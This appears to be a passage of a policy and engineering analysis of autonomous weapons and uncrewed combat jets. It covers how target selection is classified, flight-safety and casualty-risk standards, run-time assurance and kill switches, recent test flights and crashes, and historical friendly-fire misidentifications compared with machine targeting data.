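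On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. People had directed it there, and its software then reportedly picked out what it identified as propane tanks, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. If the operators had selected the station, the software chose only which part of it to hit. If they had sent the drone to that part of the city to find something worth attacking, the software selected the target. Investigators can learn from the wreckage what the computer was able to do, but they would also need the operators' orders to tell these two cases apart. In either case, the station was a lawful target only if it was a military objective at the time.

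The YFQ-44A is designated as an aircraft, with Y standing for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed. Under current US plans, a human will choose its targets, which makes it semi-autonomous. Its classification under the UN text depends on whether its mission software could select a target if allowed to. The missile it carries must be classified separately. When a YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120, an aircraft with a commander launches a munition, and somebody must still have selected the target.

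The table applies the definitions to each system. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not official rulings. Those marked "unconfirmed" rest on disputed or second-hand facts.

| System | Aircraft or munition? | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under the UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | Munition | Semi-autonomous, if the crew selected the target | Probably outside, because of the exception for specific targets |
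| Harpy | Munition | Autonomous | Probably inside |
| Switchblade 600 (early versions) | Munition | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Altius 600 and 700, armed | Munition | Semi-autonomous as reportedly used, operator-supervised as marketed (unconfirmed) | Open to dispute, since capability and actual use point in different directions |
| V2U | Munition | Autonomous (unconfirmed) | Inside (unconfirmed) |
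| YFQ-44A | Aircraft | Semi-autonomous under current plans | Depends on what its mission software can do (unconfirmed) |

### The tank formation that scattered

The Pentagon and the UN chair both use a particular formation as an example of a group that people have selected. In a July 2026 article in Just Security, Noah Tan describes a scenario in which that example is hard to apply. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Tan thinks doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice, and he wants the Pentagon to clarify its definition.

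Part of the answer is in a sentence of the directive that Tan does not quote, which states that a particular model of tank is not a specific target group. The answer therefore depends on how the swarm recognises the tanks. Suppose there were six tanks, and a reconnaissance drone has kept them all in view and passes their current positions to the swarm. Each is still a tank that the brigade selected, so the attack remains semi-autonomous.

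If nobody has watched the tanks since the first sighting, and the drones search for anything that looks like the same model, the software would be choosing from a class of targets, and the swarm would be acting as an autonomous weapon under both definitions. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in the twenty minutes before the launch alone, so by the time the swarm arrives the six tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Other tanks of that model may be there too, and in Ukraine some could belong to the attacker's own side, because both armies use T-72s.

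Many real cases would fall in between. The drones might find four tanks a few hundred metres from the last known position, with fresh tracks leading to them. These are very probably the right tanks, but neither definition sets a required probability. The wording Bangladesh proposed would have helped a little, because the brigade would have had to determine each tank individually, and the exception would not have covered a swarm with no means of telling them apart.

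The law of attack is stricter than the classification here. In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack. On that view, verifying the formation does not remove the duty to verify the tank that a drone is about to hit. The ICRC holds that users must account for changes they can reasonably foresee between activation and strike. A brigade could reasonably foresee that tank crews will scatter when they expect an attack.

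The brigade can deal with much of this before launch. It can limit the search area, set a maximum age for the last confirmed sighting, and program what the swarm does once that time has passed. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut the radio link, the weapon can only end the engagement, and the tanks escape and may kill the brigade's soldiers the next day. A brigade that will not accept that risk needs a weapon that the military has tested and approved as autonomous, because searching for tanks by type is a different task from following six that someone has already found.

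### A test for a new system

Someone who has to classify a new system can begin with three questions.

A vehicle that its users plan to land and fly again needs an aircraft's flight-safety standards and a named commander, even if it closely resembles a missile. Munition standards are usually enough for a vehicle that never lands and destroys itself in every attack. Some vehicles need both. Anduril's Roadrunner-M, a jet-powered interceptor, explodes when it attacks but can fly back and land if there is nothing to hit, so it should meet aircraft standards for landing and munition standards for its warhead.

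**Can the weapon be stopped after launch?** If nothing can stop it, the user has to make every judgement before launch, and the standard should limit how long the weapon may fly. If a person can stop it, testers should check how late in the flight this is still possible and what happens without a communications link. Software that can only call off a strike does not make the weapon autonomous, but if it then attacks something else, it has selected a target.

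**Who chose the target?** The answer should name a person, the object that person chose, and the time of the last reliable sighting. It should also explain how the weapon, on arrival, will distinguish that object from similar ones nearby. If the users can give only a description, such as "tanks in this area", the software is selecting the targets, and an assessor should treat the weapon as autonomous even if the manufacturer calls it semi-autonomous.

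## Setting the flight-safety standard

Airworthiness rules for crewed aircraft protect the people aboard, people on the ground and people in other aircraft. An aircraft with nobody aboard does not need an ejection seat, an oxygen supply or the rules that cover them. Removing the crew does not change the danger to people under the approach path or to passengers in an airliner crossing it.

### What the military rules require

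American military engineers use the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C), which covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The handbook is guidance only, and nobody may cite it as a requirement. Each service's airworthiness authority uses it to list the criteria a particular aircraft must meet. Under an earlier edition, which GlobalSpec reproduces in part, the risk of losing aircrew may not apply to an uncrewed aircraft, but the risks to other people, property and the environment do. The authority may also tailor the criteria for a design that its owners regard as "expendable".

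NATO's code for larger drones, *STANAG 4671*, adapts European civil rules for small aeroplanes to military drones of 150 kilograms to 20 tonnes that regularly share airspace with other traffic. The 2009 edition defines a failure as catastrophic if it could end in an uncontrolled crash that kills someone. Each such failure must occur less than once in a million flight hours. If designers cannot achieve that, the authority may exceptionally accept a rate of one in 100,000 flight hours for all catastrophic failures combined. Codes for crewed aircraft treat any crash as catastrophic, but if a drone steers itself into an empty field and breaks up, the NATO code classes the failure as "hazardous", a less serious category.

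The current edition, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), is still meant to match the minimum standard for small crewed aeroplanes as closely as practicable. But it leaves out much of what an uncrewed fighter does. According to the Australian military regulator's manual, DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, the code does not cover releasing weapons, supersonic flight, avoiding other aircraft or protecting the control link from deliberate interference. It also excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which nobody has fixed the flight profile in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. This fairly describes flight under mission software that works out its own tactics, so a certificate under the code is good evidence about the airframe but only weak evidence about the machine pilot. Australia adds its own requirements for many of the gaps.

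Both the NATO code and the American range rules rely on the idea of an "equivalent level of safety". In certification, this means that a designer who cannot meet a rule as written may show that another method protects people equally well. A drone has no pilot to look out of the window, for instance, so its designer might offer radar and a ground observer instead. More broadly, the phrase means that an uncrewed aircraft should put other people at no more risk than a crewed one would. The two may still crash at different rates. A drone that crashes five times as often as a fighter, but over land with a tenth as many people, puts fewer people at risk.

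American test ranges apply the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) to experimental drones that do not yet have an airworthiness certificate. A drone test must carry no more risk than a test of a piloted aircraft. The range can meet this requirement by keeping the drone over empty land or by showing that it will cause less than one casualty per million flight hours. If there is too little data to calculate the risk, the range commander may accept a qualitative judgement. The commander may also waive the limit if the mission justifies it, but should record the decision, preferably before the flight.

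### Calculating expected casualties

The formula for the second option is short:

Expected casualties per flight hour = crash rate × lethal area × population density × share of people unsheltered

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) explains each term. The crash rate is the number of crashes per flight hour. The lethal area is the ground that the wreck sweeps, plus about 30 centimetres on every side to allow for a person's size. For an aircraft that glides down, it includes the distances covered in the last six feet of descent and in the slide afterwards. The last term is the share of people with no building or vehicle to protect them. Many analysts set it to 1, which is sensible for a jet of several tonnes because it would go through most roofs. The original formula also includes the chance that the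 wreck kills a person it strikes, which analysts usually set to 1 as well.

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed jet crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, and its wreck sweeps 0.001 square kilometres, a strip about 8 metres wide and 125 metres long. It flies over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors. This gives 5 casualties per million flight hours, five times the limit.

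| Crash rate | People per square kilometre | Expected casualties per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 50 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 50,000 hours | 50 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 2,000 (a town) | 200 |

An air force can bring the figure down to 1 by moving the route to land with 10 people per square kilometre, or by making the jet crash a fifth as often. Moving the route is much easier to verify because census figures already exist, while proving a lower crash rate takes a great deal of flying. According to the 2001 supplement, 300 hours without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than about 1 in 100 hours. This follows a rule of thumb that the highest likely rate is 3 divided by the hours flown. By that rule, the air force would need 30,000 crash-free hours to show a rate no worse than 1 in 10,000 hours, and 150,000 to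 show 1 in 50,000. Fifty jets each flying 300 hours a year would take two years to reach the first total and ten to reach the second. The rule also assumes that the aircraft does not change, so strictly, a new version of the flight software restarts the count.

The limit of one death per million flight hours comes from crewed aviation. Between 1980 and 1998, US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours, including sailors on carrier decks and the victims of the 1998 Italian cable car disaster. The limit was therefore a little stricter than the Navy's own record. The 2018 criteria made it stricter still by counting serious injuries as well as deaths.

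An average can hide a short period of great danger. Suppose the same jet spends 59 minutes of every hour over desert with one person per square kilometre, and one minute over the town in the table. Its average is about 3.4 casualties per million hours, nearly all from the minute over the town. Ranges therefore tell planners to keep away from towns, schools, hospitals and stadiums regardless of the average, especially during take-off and landing.

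The formula also leaves out people in other aircraft. Ranges protect them by reserving airspace, sending a crewed chase aircraft to look out for traffic, or having controllers use radar to keep other aircraft away. None of these would be easy on a busy day in a war.

A crash rate per hour makes little sense for a missile, because every flight ends in an impact. Safety in a test depends almost entirely on who is underneath, so ranges clear the ground along the missile's path. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) gives ranges a separate set of rules for ballistic missiles.

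### Run-time assurance

Engineers can test a program that has learned to fly combat manoeuvres in millions of simulated fights, and still not know what it will do in the next one. Run-time assurance is a way to fly such a program without having to prove that it is always right. It works like this:

1. Engineers write down the limits that the aircraft must never break, such as a minimum height, a maximum load on the wings and a boundary on the map.
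2. Many times a second, the complex program proposes a command.
3. A monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft, and checks that a recovery manoeuvre from there would still keep it within the limits.
4. If it would, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise a simple backup controller, which engineers have been able to verify thoroughly, takes over and flies the recovery.
5. Once the aircraft is safely inside its limits again, the monitor hands control back.

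The third step is the difficult one, because the monitor has to act before the jet reaches the limit. Suppose a jet is losing height at 100 metres per second, and the backup controller can pull up with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The pull-up uses 125 metres of height, half a second of delay adds another 50, and a sensible margint might be 50 more. The monitor must then take over at 225 metres. If it acts much earlier, it will interrupt good attacks, and if it acts much later, the jet will hit the ground.

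Crewed fighters already carry a similar system. Since 2014, American F-16s have had automatic ground-collision avoidance, which compares the jet's path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had blacked out. The system responds the same way whether the danger comes from an unconscious pilot or a program's error.

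A monitor depends on a complete list of limits and accurate sensors. If the list omits fuel, the mission program can obey every limit and still leave the jet without enough fuel to get home. A flight-safety monitor also won't catch mistakes in choosing targets, which need separate tests.

Run-time assurance is a major reason to keep flight autonomy separate from mission autonomy. The flight software carries out the mission program's requests only within limits that the program cannot change, so the air force can load new tactics every week without recertifying the flight controls. It can also require less evidence about the tactics. Under the 2009 NATO code, the more harm a piece of software could do by failing, the more rigorously engineers must develop it. If two independent parts would both have to fail to cause the harm, engineers may lower the requirement for each part by one level.

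The mission program needs to run separately from the flight software, on its own processor or a capped share of one, so that a crash in the mission program does not freeze the flight controls. Even with this separation, firing a missile immediately changes the jet's weight and balance, and the flight software has to adjust for that. Testers should therefore repeat some flights after any update that changes how the jet carries or releases weapons.

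### Lost links and kill switches

Any drone can lose its radio link, and many are built to fly to a preset point when this happens and circle or land there. Under the 2001 supplement, reviewers check whether the route to that point crosses towns or airspace boundaries, and whether any mountain or mast stands higher than the drone will fly. They also ask what happens if GPS fails at the same time, and what the drone does if it reaches the point and nobody regains control. Flight autonomy can be an advantage here, since a jet that can land itself need not circle until its fuel runs out. Whether an armed aircraft may still fire after losing its link is a question about human control.

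A flight termination system ends the flight of an aircraft that no longer responds and is heading somewhere dangerous. It may shut off the engine, set the controls so that the aircraft tumbles, open a parachute or fire an explosive charge. Some systems activate automatically if they lose power or stop receiving a signal. Reviewers want the system to have its own antenna, receiver and power supply, so that the fault that disabled the aircraft does not disable the system too. They also check who may use it, and whether the rules could lead someone to destroy a healthy aircraft by mistake.

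That last feature makes sense on a test range but would be disastrous in a war, because an enemy with a jammer could bring down every aircraft in reach. An enemy who obtained the codes could do so without jamming. Leaving the feature out is also risky. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 stealth drone. Iran claimed to have taken it over electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In either case, a reliable way to destroy the drone could have kept Iran from recovering it intact.

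No design removes this conflict, but an air force can settle it differently for each part of a flight. Over a test range or its own towns, where a runaway jet threatens the public and the enemy is usually far away, a kill switch that accepts only encrypted, authenticated commands is worth the risk. Beyond the front line, the force can disable the radio command and rely on a boundary stored aboard the jet, which it may not cross. The jet then needs a second way to find its position, since an enemy could otherwise feed it false GPS signals that place it outside the boundary. Someone must be responsible for the decision to switch between the two arrangements, and test crews should practise the switch.

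Problems with the link can also make the weapons dangerous to people. DASA's manual tells designers to consider extra interlocks, so that a corrupted signal cannot arm a weapon, and to have weapons go to a predetermined safe state when the link fails. DASA also points out that pilots sometimes see or feel that a missile has failed to leave its rail. An uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard to notice this, so it needs sensors that can alert the ground crew to a missile stuck halfway out before anyone approaches the aircraft.

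### Arming and fuzing a missile

A missile's main safeguard against exploding too soon is its fuze. Under the usual American and NATO design rules, a fuze needs at least two independent safety features, each unlocked by a different physical event. An air-to-air missile might require both a deliberate launch signal and the sustained push of its rocket motor. Even then, the fuze arms the warhead only once the missile is a safe distance from the aircraft. Before anyone starts the arming sequence, the chance of accidental arming must be below one in a million.

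These rules suit a machine pilot well. Its software cannot imitate the push of a rocket motor, so a mistaken launch command cannot arm a missile that is still on the rail. The rules are harder to apply to loitering munitions. Many leave a tube gently and fly on an electric motor, so the fuze has to rely on weaker signs of flight, such as airspeed or time since launch. A munition that can return, like the Roadrunner-M interceptor, also needs a way to make its warhead safe again and a way for the ground crew to confirm that this has worked.

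### What the test flights have shown

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began with simulated dogfights before arranging the first real ones between an AI-flown jet and a crewed fighter. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, partly by using head-on gun attacks that American training rules forbid as too dangerous.

For the real flights, DARPA used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights in the program, and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Testers started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes against a crewed F-16, with the two jets coming within about 600 metres of each other at 1,900 kilometres an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch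 that could disconnect the AI. DARPA reported that the pilots did not need the switch during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

This was an achievement, and the software could not have been changed so quickly without the safety pilots and the jet's automatic cut-outs. But 21 flights are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all of them had been faultless, the rate of serious problems could still be as high as one flight in seven by the rule of thumb above.

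The flights of 2025 and 2026 went further, some with a safety pilot aboard and some without. Helsing's Centaur flew long-range engagements in a Gripen E with a pilot who could take over. The American CCAs have nobody aboard. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A two months later. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that a third design, Talon Blue, has since flown too. Testing these jets over empty land provides part of the protection that a safety pilot would. Both American missile shots took place in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

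In September 2026 the Air Force announced plans to fly its CCAs with crewed aircraft in a large exercise, Emerald Flag (Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Unlike flying a lone jet over the desert, flying them together tests the risk to other aircraft.

### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the autopilot had miscalculated the jet's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault lay in a new high-performance autopilot the company had developed for the prototype. The company changed the software, a joint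 review with the Air Force endorsed the change, and flights resumed on 20 May, Defense One (2026) reported.

An autopilot uses weight and balance figures to calculate how much to move the control surfaces. If the figures are wrong, it can raise the nose too much or too little, and just after take-off the aircraft has very little height in which to recover. The published findings do not cover how the wrong figure arose or whether a monitor was active.

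Even so, two lessons seem fairly safe. First, the fault was in flight autonomy, the supposedly settled part of the software, and had nothing to do with tactics, so a standard that required close scrutiny only of the AI would have missed it. Second, a run-time monitor would have helped only if it had its own estimate of weight and balance, because the autopilot's figures would have given it the same error.

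Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". His argument is reasonable for tests over the desert, where losing a prototype is much better than finding the same fault in fifty jets at a base in Germany. It would not justify flying the same prototype from an airfield next to a town.

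### Mishap rates with and without a pilot aboard

Older drones crashed far more often than fighters. In the early 2000s, the US Predator had roughly 30 serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, about ten times the F-16's rate. The larger Reaper later had only a few per 100,000, much closer to a fighter's rate. The Predator's early record came from weak engines, fragile data links and the difficulty of landing by camera. Experience and better equipment resolved much of the trouble.

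If every F-16 mishap were a crash with the lethal area in the example, a rate of 3 mishaps per 100,000 hours would cause 1.5 casualties per million hours over the same farmland. The same assumptions give 15 for the early Predator, although its wreck would have swept less ground because it was lighter and slower than a fighter.

These rates are a rough guide at best. The worst American category, Class A, depends partly on the cost of the damage, so the loss of a small, cheap drone may not count. Takeoff and landing are the riskiest parts of a flight, and they take up a much smaller share of a Reaper's 20-hour flight than of a fighter's 90-minute sortie. CCAs have not yet flown enough for a meaningful rate. For a fair comparison, an air force should publish crashes per flight as well as per hour, and count every aircraft destroyed, whatever its price.

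A software fault can also disable many aircraft at once. In February 2007, several American F-22s lost much of their navigation and communications to the same software fault as they crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan. The pilots could see their tanker aircraft and followed them back to Hawaii. A dozen uncrewed jets with a similar fault might all have crashed into the sea. The formula would give the same long-run average for twelve crashes in one day as for one a month for a year, so a standard should also require a backup that does not share the main software.

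### Whether cheap aircraft deserve a lower bar

Supporters of expendable aircraft argue that crewed-aircraft standards would make them too expensive and too slow to build, and that a force that refuses to lose drones will lose pilots instead. The argument is right about the aircraft itself. Suppose a jet costs 20 million dollars and crashes once in 10,000 flight hours. Crashes then cost its owner 2,000 dollars per flight hour. Making it crash a fifth as often would save 1,600 dollars an hour, which may well justify the engineering. If the jet cost 2 million dollars, the saving would be only 160 dollars an hour, and a sensible owner might prefer to accept the higher crash rate.

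A crashing drone endangers the same strip of ground as a crewed jet of the same size, however little it cost. The owner of a cheap drone has less reason to prevent crashes, so the people below depend more on the rules. So do the ground crews who have to stand next to the weapons and the pilots of crewed fighters who fly in formation with the drone.

Low weight is a better reason to relax the rules. NATO's code for light drones (2014) allows authorities to drop a number of requirements for a drone that would strike with less than 66 joules. A one-kilogram quadcopter flying at 40 kilometres an hour is just under that limit. A 15-kilogram loitering munition at 110 kilometres an hour has about 7,000 joules of kinetic energy, not counting the warhead, so the exemption doesn't apply to it.

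Others would set a stricter standard than the one for crewed aviation. When EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, consulted on civil drones, it wanted catastrophic failures in the riskiest operations to be rarer than one in 100 million flight hours. Several commenters complained that its limits were stricter than those for crewed aircraft, and the agency replied that the figures follow from its overall safety targets. An air force that wants to fly armed jets over cities every day should expect similar demands, but for one that trains over the sea and the desert, they would add years of work and protect hardly anyone.

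An air force can therefore reasonably accept a higher rate of lost aircraft for a cheap drone, provided it causes no more than one casualty per million hours among people who did not choose the risk. In practice, this means flying the less reliable drone over emptier areas and from more remote bases. In wartime a commander may have to waive the limit, for example to launch from a road beside a village before an attack arrives. Because the villagers have not agreed to the risk, and the drone's price makes no difference to them, the commander should then record who is at risk and why, as a range commander would.

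## Comparing human and machine errors in identifying targets

Air forces have counted crashes for decades, so a flight-safety standard for AI pilots can start from the human crash record. No comparable public figure exists for how often human pilots mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for an enemy, so it is hard to test whether an AI pilot identifies targets to "the same standard as a human pilot". The evidence on human errors consists mainly of a few thoroughly investigated disasters and of casualty records that armies kept for other purposes.

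### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how it happened in its review, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

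The fighters normally entered the zone each day and searched it by radar before anyone else arrived. The day's schedule gave no flight times for the helicopters, only the words "as required", so the F-15 pilots did not know that the Black Hawks were already there. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled the traffic, knew about the helicopters but did not mention them either time the F-15 pilots reported unknown contacts. The Black Hawk crews could not hear these calls because they were on a different radio frequency.

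The pilots then tried to identify the helicopters electronically, by sending a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The Black Hawks were using a code meant for flights outside the zone, as their crews routinely did because nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the accident board blamed this code for the lack of an answer. But an Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the pilots described, some of their attempts should have produced a reply regardless of the code. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters. The lead pilot said that day that he had received a friendly answer in the encrypted mode. He later testified that it had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system fault. Investigators never determined why the electronic check failed.

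The pilots made the last check by eye. The lead pilot made one pass and looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds. The wingman looked for two to three seconds, from further away. Black Hawks with fuel tanks on their stub wings look somewhat like Hinds, the Soviet-made helicopters that Iraq flew with weapons on their stub wings. The lead pilot decided they were Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement. Each pilot fired one missile.

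The pilots also had orders to report any unidentified aircraft to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, who could have stopped the attack, but they did not contact him. He heard them discussing the intercept but did not expect them to fire so soon. The pilots had no reason to hurry, since the helicopters were slow and threatened nobody. According to the mission director, the fighters could have flown to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them. The task force's commander suspected that rivalry played a part, because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter kill.

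One official who worked on the case said there were more than 130 separate mistakes. Until that morning, crews in the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

A machine pilot would have had no desire to beat the F-16s, and engineers could have programmed it to hold fire until the officer on the AWACS replied. It might also have given more weight to a one-second friendly answer. But it would have worked from the same schedule. If its designers had programmed it with the rule that no friendly aircraft enters the zone before the fighters, it would have started from the same false assumption as the two pilots.

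### Korean Air Lines 007

On 31 August 1983 (1 September local time), a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, did not receive the cockpit recordings until January 1993. According to the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of ICAO's second investigation, the autopilot was holding a constant heading instead of following the planned route, so the airliner drifted north of it for more than five hours without the crew noticing.

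An American RC-135 spy plane had been circling off the Kamchatka Peninsula that night. When the airliner flew past it towards Soviet territory, air-defence staff assumed the airliner was the RC-135, since it behaved much as earlier intruders had. Fighters over Kamchatka failed to catch it. As it approached Sakhalin Island, the command centre there received a provisional identification of it as an RC-135, but within twenty minutes the centre's plots showed "one military aircraft". At 17:53 UTC, 33 minutes before the missiles hit, commanders declared the aircraft a combat target and ordered its destruction if it crossed the border.

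The staff did make some checks, but these could not distinguish an RC-135 spy plane from an airliner. Someone suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. The fighter pilot, Major Gennadiy Osipovich, sent an electronic query and got no reply, but only Soviet aircraft could have answered it.

About nine minutes before the missiles hit, an officer said that the target might be a passenger aircraft. Another replied that it could not be if it had no lights. Osipovich reported that its lights were on, and his controllers told him to signal to it and force it to land. He flashed his own lights and fired more than 200 cannon rounds as a warning. According to his own account, which ICAO took from Soviet newspaper interviews, the rounds were armour-piercing and he had no tracers, which would have been visible in the dark. He did not try the radio because retuning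 it would have cut him off from his controllers.

The airliner then climbed to 35,000 feet with permission from controllers in Tokyo, and the Soviet side took the climb for evasion. The airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, and commanders ordered Osipovich to fire before it did. A later Russian report claimed that the airliner had ignored proper attempts to contact it. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007* called that a gross misrepresentation, and the cockpit recording contains no sign that the crew knew a fighter was there.

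President Reagan said that no pilot could have mistaken a 747 for anything but an airliner. *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that American intelligence agencies eventually concluded that the Soviets probably did not know what they were attacking. But Osipovich, the Soviet pilot, told The New York Times in 1996 that he had seen two rows of windows and known the plane was a civilian type. He added that such a plane could be converted for military use, and that nobody on the ground had asked him what type it was. At the time of the attack, he had reported that it was too dark to tell. If his later memory is right, he had the decisive evidence, but it never reached the people giving the orders.

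The Soviet commanders and the F-15 pilots both began with a strong expectation, and their checks were too weak to overturn it. Anyone testing a machine pilot should therefore examine both whether it carries out each check and whether the result would have been different if the target had been an airliner.

### What the casualty records show

Colonel Kenneth Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* reviewed medical records from most of the twentieth century's wars and found that friendly fire caused a fairly steady 10 to 15 per cent of casualties. Armies had long believed that it caused few of their losses. An earlier study of 269 incidents, which the American officer Charles Shrader completed in 1982, put the share at under 2 per cent of all battle casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*.

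A gap this large suggests that the records are poor, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* explains why. Friendly fire is embarrassing and can end careers, and casualty forms had no entry for it. In Vietnam, clerks filed such deaths under headings like "misadventure". As early as 1758, George Washington's detachment exchanged fire with another British unit in the fog, and he left the mistake out of his report the next day.

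Even with good records, the percentage of combat deaths caused by friendly fire would not show how often people misidentify targets, because it depends heavily on how many people the enemy killed. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths, or 24 per cent, according to *Who Goes There*. George Cahlink's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* gives a preliminary figure of about 11 per cent of 115 battle deaths for the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war. If Iraq had killed 965 Americans in 1991, the same 35 deaths would have been 3.5 per cent of the total, though American soldiers and pilots would have been no better at identifying targets.

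Only about 10 per cent of friendly-fire incidents from 1990 to 1999 involved an attack from the air, according to a Pentagon analysis reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*. To calculate its pilots' error rate, an air force would need to know how many unidentified aircraft or vehicles they met, how many harmless ones they mistook for enemies, and how many enemies they let pass.

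### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran has the same gap. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged by early October, including at least 45 Reaper drones. The losses also include four F-15E fighters, one that went down over Iran and three that friendly fire destroyed over Kuwait.

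CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. The pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was later suspected. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former pilot said that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder first and, if no friendly code comes back, go closer to look. Both checks failed over Iraq in 1994. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on.

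According to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Newsday's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman then announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire", so researchers who compile these incidents will have to search for both terms.

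Friendly forces therefore destroyed three times as many F-15Es as were lost over Iran, but that ratio doesn't show how often they mistake a friendly jet for an enemy. There is no public count of how often pilots and missile crews met a friendly jet and held their fire. If they did so 30,000 times, three mistakes would be a rate of about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if they did so 3,000 times. The three jets also went down in a single incident, possibly because of one person, so they may amount to one mistake.

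Some errors cannot be clearly classified as human or machine. In 2003, for example, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and killed its crew, according to The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*.

### What is known about machines

The best-known figures for machines come from Ukraine, where many drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves for the last stretch. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The share rose mainly because jamming can no longer stop a drone by cutting its radio link in the final seconds.

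This large improvement is mostly in steering, since an operator has usually chosen the target in these attacks. If the operator mistakes an ambulance for a supply truck and the drone hits it, the attack still counts as a success.

Hit counts also depend on who produces them. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled drones close to Russian bomber bases and attacked the aircraft on the ground. It said drones that lost their signal had continued with the help of AI. It also said the attack had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those.

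Identifying a lawful target also takes more than recognising an object correctly. The software on the Russian drone that hit the Zaporizhzhia petrol station may well have recognised the propane tanks correctly, but that alone did not make the station a lawful target. The American uncrewed jets' missile shots at simulated targets provide little evidence on this question.

A few older published tests concern recognition. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been using Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition program. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent. This is one of the few public comparisons of people and software on the same task, but it doesn't include how often each identified a tank where there was none.

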